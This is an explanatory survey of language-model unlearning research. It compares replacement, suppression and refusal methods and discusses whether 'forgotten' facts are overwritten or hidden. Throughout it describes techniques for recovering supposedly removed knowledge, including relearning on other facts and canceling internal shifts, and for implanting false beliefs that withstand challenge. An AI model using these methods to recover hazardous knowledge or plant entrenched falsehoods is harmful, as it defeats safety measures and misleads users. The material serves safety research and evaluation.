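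That reply reveals nothing true about either job, but it repeats 11 of the 14 words in the correct answer. The judge's scores had a 0.924 correlation with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so the judge probably responded to the wording. AltPO trains a model to produce this kind of sentence, which keeps the structure of the correct answer but changes the facts. The judge's mistake could therefore inflate the leak rate more for AltPO than for a method that produces refusals or gibberish.

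Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this. Three of the ten audited replies came from AltPO, and the reader judged all three to be real leaks. They scored 0.953, 0.646 and 0.412, so a threshold high enough to exclude the architect and the journalist would also exclude the lower two. The third disagreement was a real leak from SimNPO that scored 0.190, just below the current threshold.

Ten replies, picked to cover a range of cases, are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong, but they do show that some of AltPO's leaks are serious. One reply gave the correct literary prize, the Prix Goncourt, and another repeated almost the whole true answer about an author's themes. The highest-scoring leak, however, revealed only that Al-Kuwaiti is male, which a model could guess.

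Gupta and colleagues didn't test a retrained model with the same attacks, so we can't tell how many of the 241 AltPO leaks were guesses. In the study of indirect TOFU questions described earlier, a retrained model leaked on 23.75% of direct questions, although that study used a different model, judge and split. AltPO's true leak rate would be that low only if about two-thirds of its recorded leaks were false alarms.

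There is some evidence that guessing is not the main explanation for the leaks. If they mostly came from easily guessed facts, every model should have leaked on the same questions. But AltPO's scores on matching prompts correlated at only 0.04 with NPO's, −0.02 with SimNPO's and 0.19 with RMU's. A noisy judge would also lower these correlations, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Translated questions produced far fewer recorded leaks. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and discarded one translation that had lost its meaning. Across the four unlearned models, 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. For AltPO, the rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% in French and Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

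The low leak rates in other languages don't show that the forgetting carried over to them. Gupta and colleagues counted a reply in these languages as a leak if its ROUGE score was above 0.3, a different measure from the one they used for English. If they compared the replies with the English answers, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would score close to zero. The four unlearned models also had almost identical leak rates in every language, which suggests that the rates depended more on the questions and the scoring than on the unlearning method. They didn't test the original model this way, so it might have scored just as low.

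In *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), published by Microsoft Research on November 30, the same researchers describe a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Their English results support this, though they come from one small model and two invented authors. But all eight kinds of prompt ask for the forgotten fact itself, and Gupta and colleagues leave multi-hop recovery to future work. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model trained with AltPO keeps giving its invented answers when a question involves the same fact indirectly.

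## Whether the old knowledge is overwritten or covered

The leaks from AltPO show that some supposedly forgotten facts were still in the model. Where a fact didn't leak, there are two possible explanations. Training may have overwritten it, so that the weights no longer carry any information about it. Or training may have covered it, leaving the fact in the weights but making the model say something else. The new answer looks the same either way, but the two explanations make different predictions:

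| Test | If the fact is overwritten | If the fact is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model further on other forgotten facts | The old answer stays lost | The old answer comes back |
| Examine the model's internal signals | The true answer looks like any other wrong guess | The true answer still stands out |
| Challenge the new answer, or ask for longer reasoning | The model keeps its answer or makes another guess | The model may go back to the old answer |

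If a model returns to the old answer in the last test, it must still have that answer. But the test can't show that the old answer is gone, because a model that keeps giving the new one may have both.

A model's knowledge can be covered without unlearning. A study in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication about the internal workings of language models, examines a model that gets multiple-choice questions wrong in a harmful context but answers the same questions correctly without it.

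### A strict definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a model had learned that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. With *Y* as the true answer, θ as the weights before unlearning and *U* as the unlearning process, the condition is

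$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

This has an awkward consequence for replacement. If 1948 and 1949 are the only candidates, a developer who trains the model to say 1949 because it is false has removed nothing, since anyone who knows how the developer chose the answer can work out the truth. If there are *n* equally likely candidates and the developer picks one wrong answer at random, the new answer still reveals

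$$\log_2\frac{n}{n-1} \text{ bits}$$

about the true one. That is 1 bit for two candidates, 0.42 for four and only 0.014 for a hundred. The remaining information is negligible for somebody's occupation but complete for a yes-or-no question. A guess made without regard to the truth avoids this problem, because it is sometimes right by accident.

### Further training on other forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger then tested whether unlearning removes knowledge in practice. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of facts, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that should not help the model guess the others, so if it could then answer questions about the fifth group, the answers had presumably still been in the weights after unlearning.

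Three of the four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. The fourth contained randomly generated birthdays, which the model first had to learn.

The study compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term, and RMU disrupts the model's internal signals. Random incorrect answer (RIA) is the closest to replacement. It trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question. With four options, the model is trained on three contradictory statements, and the true answer can be identified because it is the only option left out.

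RIA lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. This is consistent with the AltPO ablation, in which training on alternatives alone left the true answer favored. On facts from pretraining, the further training then brought accuracy close to its original level, whichever method they had used. They measured this as

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after further training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

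and it was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Giving the original model the same extra training makes the comparison fairer, because both models get the same practice with the question format.

The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on four-option questions. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 31%. An unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 70%, and its margin above chance would be 83% of the original model's. The correction is too small to change the conclusion.

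Stronger unlearning didn't remove the facts either. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, further training still brought back much of the knowledge of historical dates. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove the facts.

For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but those of gradient difference and RIA were much lower, at under 35%. In a related experiment, fine-tuning on the birthdays gave 98% accuracy. If the original model did about as well here, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 34%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same further training, so the two methods had left almost nothing to recover.

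Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although only one of their datasets contained facts taught this way. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so making a model forget TOFU's fictional authors may be weak evidence that the same method can remove knowledge of Harry Potter or a real person. This caution applies especially to AltPO, which has its best results on TOFU. On facts from pretraining, neither RIA, which only trains toward false answers, nor gradient difference, which only trains away from the true one, removed much. AltPO's loss combines both kinds of training and might remove more than either does alone.

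### From "recoverable" to "never removed"

The inference from these results needs several premises:

1. After unlearning, the model fails a set of test questions.
2. After further training on other facts, it answers most of them.
3. The other facts neither contain the test answers nor help anyone guess them.
4. The model can't work out the answers from knowledge that the unlearning didn't target.
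5. Therefore the answers were still in the weights after unlearning, and the unlearning had only covered them.

The main objection is that further training can also teach the model or cue it, and teaching would violate the third premise. This objection applies to the relearning test on the Harry Potter model, because the excerpts supplied names from the books. Deeb and Roger answer it better, by comparing with a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. If training on the other birthdays had taught anything useful, that model should have improved too, but it stayed near chance.

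That control covers only the invented birthdays, but the 88% comes from real facts. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that was never trained on those facts, so there is no equivalent control for them. For the exam questions, the training and test groups at least came from different subject areas, so training on one group is unlikely to have directly taught the model the answers to the other.

Cueing is less of a problem for the argument. Practice with lettered questions may make the model more likely to answer, but a cue can only bring out a fact the model still holds, so if a cue is enough to recover the fact, the unlearning covered it rather than overwriting it.

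The fourth premise is the weakest. A model that has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded may still know that it was founded three years after the Second World War ended. Further training on other dates could encourage the model to use such clues. In that case, unlearning would have overwritten the date but left it deducible, as in the multi-hop examples. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, but real historical dates only roughly fit that description.

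Even so, this can't easily explain the whole recovery, because the model had the same background knowledge just after unlearning, when it was failing the questions. The 88% probably overestimates how much knowledge the methods had covered rather than overwritten, but the true share is likely to be large.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is definitely hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half couldn't have lost anything. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and further training raised it to 83%.

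Failing to recover the facts would be weaker evidence, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Uncovering some facts would then not reveal the others.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined the internal signals of publicly available models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

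*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%, as if they were guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

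The other nine hadn't necessarily lost the knowledge. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer came first on only 32% to 47% of questions. But unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in a consistent direction on cybersecurity questions, and canceling this shift raised the share to between 72% and 84%. If these percentages cover the same questions as the main count, such models would not have been among the 14, even though they had kept many of the answers.

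The methods seem to cover knowledge in different ways. Under gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the correct answer appears to form partway through the model's layers before later layers suppress it. Other methods disrupt the model's processing whenever the text is about cybersecurity. A 2024 post, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, had already described RMU this way. Its intervention to counter the disruption recovered a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge but not all of it, so a method can cover some knowledge and also remove some.

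None of the six methods that 凤凰网 names trains a model toward a replacement answer. TAR, one of the four suppression methods, is designed to resist later tampering. CUT comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which is also the source of the test questions. K-FADE comes from *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which reports that the method makes a model output gibberish on a narrow range of subjects. The finding is therefore evidence about suppression and disruption, and it doesn't show that AltPO or a name swap would leave the same amount of old knowledge in the model.

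Counting how often the true answer comes first would also be too lenient a test of replacement. In the earlier example, "dentist" comes first, so the model would appear to have forgotten "civil engineer". A fair test would leave the trained answer out of the comparison, much as the truth ratio usually does.

In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interfered with the knowledge itself. According to 凤凰网, they disabled neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, rather than refusing or producing gibberish. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, making a model lose the fact took between 44 and 273 neurons.

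Replacement methods aim for answers like "Borges", but here nobody had trained the model to give that answer. We would therefore expect a plausible wrong answer from both a model that has lost the fact and one that has learned to cover it.

### How firmly a model holds a false fact

Researchers who want a model to accept a false fact have studied the new answer more closely. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth. One of their false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their tests fall into three groups:

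| Property | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Generality | The model writes code for a smart oven, describes safety rules for a bakery or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, and a judge checks which temperature its reply fits |
| Robustness | The researchers tell the model that it has learned something false, ask it to find errors in a text that agrees with the false fact, or have another model argue against it for four turns |
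| Internal representation | Probes test whether the model's internal signals for the false statement resemble those for true ones |

One study compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second edited the model's weights directly, changing one short claim at a time. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, from an imaginary world in which the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

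Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompting changed how the model handled related tasks, but the model often abandoned the false fact under pressure. Training on documents worked much better on both counts, though the results depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges | Stricter probe failed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | All |
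| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | None |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Unreliably | None |

The false claims about earlier events are the closest to unlearning, because they contradict something in the training data but not the model's basic understanding of the world. Most replacement answers about a person do the same. The success with later events is less relevant, since the model had no old fact to replace.

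In the gravity example, the model accepted the false law only partly. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text containing that law, it correctly identified the law as false, so the true law was evidently still available.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted statements as true and the facts they contradicted as false. But it did the same when the false fact was only in the prompt, which changes no weights, so a probe can make a fact look overwritten when it is intact. The stricter probe in the table searched for any consistent difference between true statements and implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues point out that even that difference may reflect the style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

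A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model on documents so that it would accept whatever facts appeared in a special section of its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but in conversations with repeated objections, the belief was weaker than in models trained on documents about one specific fact.

These experiments suggest that AltPO's invented answers are probably shallow. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was a key reason training on them generalized better than training on paraphrases. Their documents also share a detailed background story that explains how the false fact fits with everything else. AltPO's short, contradictory answers have no such story. A developer could use the document method to write a consistent false life for a person, but this would take far more text and make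 the falsehood more persuasive.

A model may firmly hold an implanted false fact and still know the one it was meant to replace. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and found that up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on whether it kept them. In one case, the model acknowledged that baking at 350°F was common advice but still settled on the implanted temperature, 450°F. That is a success if the goal is to change what the model believes, but it would count as leakage if the goal were to make the model forget the original temperature.

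## Which material suits replacement

The best-known results for replacement come from the Harry Potter novels and 200 invented authors, and both are unusually easy material. Eldan and Russinovich, who ran the Harry Potter experiment, wrote that the books' distinctive names and expressions may have helped their method, and that non-fiction "will not possess the same density of unique terms or phrases". They were also unsure whether the method could remove ideas and concepts, which make up most of a textbook.

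### Four conditions

The way developers build replacement targets suggests that the material should have distinctive names. A name swap works because the model predicts different words once "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy". The names should also appear only in the forget set, or the training will change what the model says about other things. A chemistry textbook is full of words like "acid" and "pressure". Swapping one of them for a synonym barely changes the predictions, and swapping it for another concept changes what the text is about.

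Replacement suits facts with many interchangeable alternatives, because a wrong answer then reveals almost nothing about the right one. A person's job meets this condition, but the answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't.

Replacement suits a fact better when few other facts imply it. Developers build training targets from one passage or one question at a time, so training leaves linked facts unchanged. Those facts can reveal the old answer and contradict the new one.

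It should also do little harm if somebody believes the new answer, because the model will state it as plainly as a true one.

Some methods also need the material in a particular form. Mekala and colleagues designed AltPO for facts in question-and-answer form and say that it would need further adaptation for other formats. When Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning methods in *SHRED*, they couldn't apply preference training to news articles or novels, because free text doesn't come with pairs of better and worse answers.

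Here is how five kinds of material measure up:

| Material | Distinctive names | Interchangeable alternatives | Few facts imply it | Harmless if believed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional universe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Replacement |
| Exact passages | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Replacement or suppression |
| Public figure | Yes, but they appear everywhere | Yes | No | No | Refusal |
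| Private person's details | If the name is rare | Mostly | Usually | No | Refusal |
| Technical know-how | No | Rarely | No | No | Suppression and refusal |

### A fictional universe

For a novel, the replacement is a generic story or a different set of friends for the hero. The main difficulty is that the facts of the plot are closely connected, both in the novel and on the fan sites that discuss it.

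In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the 2023 method on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. This version left out the name swap and used only the contrast between the original and reinforced models, applied while the model answers. The researchers chose base models that had not seen the material and fine-tuned them on it, which made it possible to produce a retrained model for comparison.

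Hu and colleagues later ran their own method, SHRED, on the same benchmark. Like *UNDIAL*, it builds its targets from the model's own predictions, but changes only some of them. It selects the tokens in each text to which the model assigns the lowest probability, by default the bottom half, because these tend to be names, dates and events. At those positions it removes the true token and trains the model on the remaining probabilities. Elsewhere it keeps the original prediction as the target. A stronger variant also removes the most likely alternatives, up to 90% of the total probability, so that removing "Ron" doesn't simply make "Hermione" more likely.

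All the scores in this table measure word overlap, out of 100:

| Model | Reproducing forgotten text | Questions about forgotten text | Questions about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News, contrast alone | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| News, SHRED | 20.2 | not reported | 38.9 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
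| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Books, contrast alone | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Books, SHRED | not reported | 23.7 | 51.9 |

On the novels, the contrast stopped most of the recitation but removed hardly any knowledge. It lowered scores by 3.7 points on questions about the books and by 3.3 points on questions about the fan wiki, whose content the model should have retained. This is further evidence that the contrast needs the name swap. SHRED removed slightly more knowledge of the books than retraining did, but it lowered the score on the wiki questions by 15 points.

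Such losses are common on this benchmark. *GROM* (2026), a method that edits the model's parameters in one step, gave the retain set eight times as much weight for the novels as for the news. It explains that the novels and the wiki describe the same fictional universe. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also ranks the novels as the harder half of the benchmark, because facts that run through a long story are harder to separate from general language ability.

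The scores don't show a clear advantage over suppression. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, NPO with a retain set scored 25.0 on the books and 44.6 on the wiki, so SHRED did better on both. But in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), NPO scored 1.2 and 57.2 on the same benchmark. Its books score was far below the retrained model's, but it preserved more of the wiki than SHRED did.

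MUSE can't show replacement's main strength, though, which is fluent output. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't measure fluency, so a model that produces nonsense about Harry Potter gets the same perfect score of zero as one that has selectively forgotten him. For fiction, a fluent invention is useful and harmless. A refusal would be more honest but would get in the way of anyone who wants a story about a boy called Harry.

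The news results support some of Eldan and Russinovich's doubts about non-fiction. The contrast removed a lot of knowledge, but it also halved the score on articles the model should have retained. The forgotten and retained articles are random samples from the same news service, so further training on one group likely raised the probability of many words that are common in both. This version had no name swap, so the result doesn't show how the full recipe would perform on news.

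### Exact passages of a copyrighted text

Here the replacement is any other continuation of the passage. This is the easiest case in one respect, because reciting a text requires a long run of correct predictions. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. It will then produce 100 of them in a row with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If training lowers each token's probability to 0.90, the probability of reproducing the whole passage falls to about 0.00003. A program that always picks the most likely token would still reproduce it, so training also has to change the top choice in some places, though not everywhere. The model can keep its knowledge of the plot.

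The contrast alone brought recitation of the novels close to the retrained model's level. However, it went too far on a test of whether the removal can be detected. Shi and colleagues measured how well a membership test separates forgotten passages from passages the model has never seen, relative to the retrained model. Zero is a perfect match, and a large positive score means the forgotten passages look less like training data than new ones do. The contrast scored 56.5 on the novels and 109.6 on the news. SHRED was closer to zero, at −37.9 and −12.2, though its negative scores are some sign that the original training remained.

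Suppression may work just as well for passages. Hu and colleagues also used Hubble, a benchmark whose models learned the material during pretraining. For passages from Project Gutenberg books, the overlap with the true continuation was 0.197 before unlearning and 0.169 after retraining. SHRED and plain gradient ascent both reached 0.176 and scored the same on a test of general knowledge. The gap between the original and retrained models was small, so this is a weak test of either method.

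Replacement is unsuitable when people expect a quotation. If somebody asks for the first line of a novel, a made-up line would be falsely attributed to a real author, so the model should decline the request. A close paraphrase might still be too similar to the protected text.

### A public figure

For a famous person, the replacement is a false biography. The person's name is distinctive, but it appears in so many texts that changing a few leaves plenty of facts that imply the old answer. Many users also know the truth and will notice the change.

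In RWKU, the benchmark of 200 famous people, Jin and colleagues obtained false biographies by telling the model that it didn't know the person at all and asking it to write one. Each attempt could produce a different life. Ye and colleagues, who had found that training on such inventions damages related knowledge, also tested whether it makes a model less truthful about unrelated subjects. They used HaluEval, a benchmark for made-up information, and report the share of results without any:

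| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Refusal training | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| AltPO | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Preference for fabricated passages | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Fabricated passages only | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Every method that trains on invented facts did worse than every method that doesn't. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover and argue that the model learns a general habit of fabrication. Lost knowledge could explain part of the gap, because on Llama all three methods that use invented facts made the model lose far more of what it should have kept than the other methods did. But it doesn't explain the whole gap. On Mistral, training on fabricated passages alone removed slightly less of that knowledge than gradient ascent or refusal training did, yet the model did worse on HaluEval.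 Refusal training's improvement on Llama may be misleading, as Ye and colleagues suspect that the model refused too often and that this happened to raise its score.

Giving each person one consistent set of false facts helped only partly. When Ye and colleagues trained on these conflict-free passages instead of inconsistent ones, accuracy on the target material fell from 49% to 38%, while accuracy on other material stayed at about 57%. Calculated from these figures, the Retain Cost fell from about 0.80 to 0.65, still roughly twice NPO's 0.33.

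The damage seems to come from training on false statements, and a method can give the model new targets without using any. SHRED lowered the score for knowledge of RWKU's targets from 80.1 to 27.7 and a combined score for general abilities from 63.5 to 56.5. Cross-entropy unlearning, which was compared with SHRED, did slightly better on both, at 26.5 and 58.2, but needed a retain set.

An invented biography of a public figure has few benefits to justify the harm it does. Suppression does less damage to other knowledge, and refusal gives users an honest answer. A developer could combine the two by suppressing the facts and training the model to decline questions about the person.

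### A private person's details

A private person's details meet most of the technical conditions for replacement. There are many possible jobs, towns and telephone numbers, and few other texts mention the person. Common names are harder to isolate than rare ones, because training the model to change its answers about one John Smith may affect its answers about the others.

SHRED's results on Hubble show that new targets can work for facts learned in pretraining. For facts about particular entities, SHRED reduced overlap with the true text from 1.000 to 0.113, compared with 0.119 after retraining. Gradient ascent reduced it only to 0.394, and NPO to 0.964. The forgetting was also fairly durable on TOFU. When Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models again on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions, the average probability of the true answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU.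 The same training raised it by 0.05 even in a model that had never seen the forgotten authors.

But one of their examples shows that a false answer can still reveal part of the true one. The fictional author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. After unlearning, the model gave March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count this as a successful invention, but the year is correct. The retrained model gave August 12, 1971. A date, an address or a full name has several parts, and a method can replace one and leave another unchanged.

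The strongest objection to replacement is that a false answer can harm a real person and may conflict with the accuracy requirement in data-protection law. An admission of ignorance avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues' average over 20 substitute names often produced such an admission, so a developer can use replacement targets to get a refusal. Suppression is simpler for a telephone or account number, since the model doesn't need to produce another number.

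Training a model to refuse also has to include enough questions that it should still answer. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse questions about the forgotten TOFU authors. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.94 to 0.02 on real authors and from 0.88 to 0.02 on general facts, which suggests that it had begun to refuse almost everything.

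### Technical and hazardous know-how

A replacement for technical knowledge would be a plausible but wrong explanation or procedure. Technical knowledge meets none of the four conditions. The important words are ordinary technical terms, a step in a procedure can't be swapped for another the way a job can, and a capable model can often work out a missing step from general science.

A false answer could also be dangerous, because students, engineers and safety officers use the model too, and a wrong instruction about handling something hazardous could injure them. A refusal doesn't carry that risk, though a false answer might waste the time of someone with bad intentions.

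Most tests of unlearning on hazardous knowledge use WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Suppression and disruption can bring scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the biology questions, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 32.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. NPO lowered biology accuracy further, to 26.0%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 44.4%. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, which blocks selected internal pathways, also reports scores close to guessing.

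There is much less evidence for replacement. The nearest test of false answers is Deeb and Roger's, in which further training brought back most of the knowledge. Hu and colleagues ran SHRED on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only as a sanity check, because WMDP tests a whole field and its forget set doesn't contain every concept in the questions. SHRED can remove a token only where it appears in the text. Name swapping and relabeling have the same limitation, because each new target belongs to a particular passage or question. RMU disrupts the model's processing of a whole subject, so it can affect concepts that the forget set leaves out.

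That breadth has a cost, because hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions to be harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that originally scored 58%, and lost only the dangerous knowledge, should therefore score about

$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

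A score of 25% would mean that it had lost harmless knowledge too.

Suppressing knowledge doesn't settle what the user sees instead. Wang and colleagues' unlearned model produced strings of punctuation after a passage about vaccine research. A developer would do better to have the model refuse than give a false procedure.

### Incomplete or mistaken forget sets

All these comparisons assume the developer has the right texts. Wang and colleagues tested unlearning with damaged texts. Hiding 30% of the tokens at random raised RMU's score on the biology questions only from 32.3% to 33.8%, and having a language model rewrite the texts lowered it to 31.4%. Hiding more than 30% made forgetting noticeably worse. The important terms mostly survived these changes, and training on those terms alone worked about as well as training on the full text.

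The tests covered only RMU and NPO, and replacement is likely to be more sensitive to some kinds of damage to the text. A name swap can still be applied to a rewritten chapter that keeps the characters' names. But if an answer is missing its key fact, such as a father's job, a relabeling method has no fact to replace. Rewriting also discards the exact wording, which a developer needs to stop the model from reciting the text.

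Wang and colleagues also tried texts with watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a language model's output. Mild watermarks made little difference, but strong ones weakened forgetting and made the text unnatural. Watermarks could matter more for replacement, where another model often writes the new answers and the unlearned model learns to imitate them.

A more serious problem arises when the forget set doesn't match what the model knows. Somebody who asks a company to remove personal details can't see which ones the model learned. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 TOFU authors and 15 questions about each. The model had learned ten of the answers, but the request listed only five of those. In a second version, the request also included the five answers that the model had never learned. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probabilities of the correct answers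 were:

| Questions | Before | Request lists only known facts | Request adds unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Recall of facts about the person that were left out of the request fell hardly more than recall of facts about other authors, so forgetting didn't spread to the rest of what the model knew about the person. Adding unknown facts damaged other knowledge much more and barely improved forgetting of the requested facts.

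Kim and colleagues didn't test invented answers, but how those targets work suggests their likely effects. With relabeling, a fact missing from the request would stay in the model alongside the invented ones. If the model never knew a fact, relabeling would teach it a falsehood when it had nothing to reveal. Averaging over substitute names should be safer for such unknown facts. If the model knows nothing about a person's job, it should make similar predictions for any comparable name, so the averaged target would be close to its existing predictions and training would change little.

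Their remedy is to prompt the model for information about the person, split the reply into single claims and ask follow-up questions. They then sample several answers to each question and discard claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently. A developer could use the resulting list to decide which answers need replacing, although it would still miss any knowledge the questions don't elicit.
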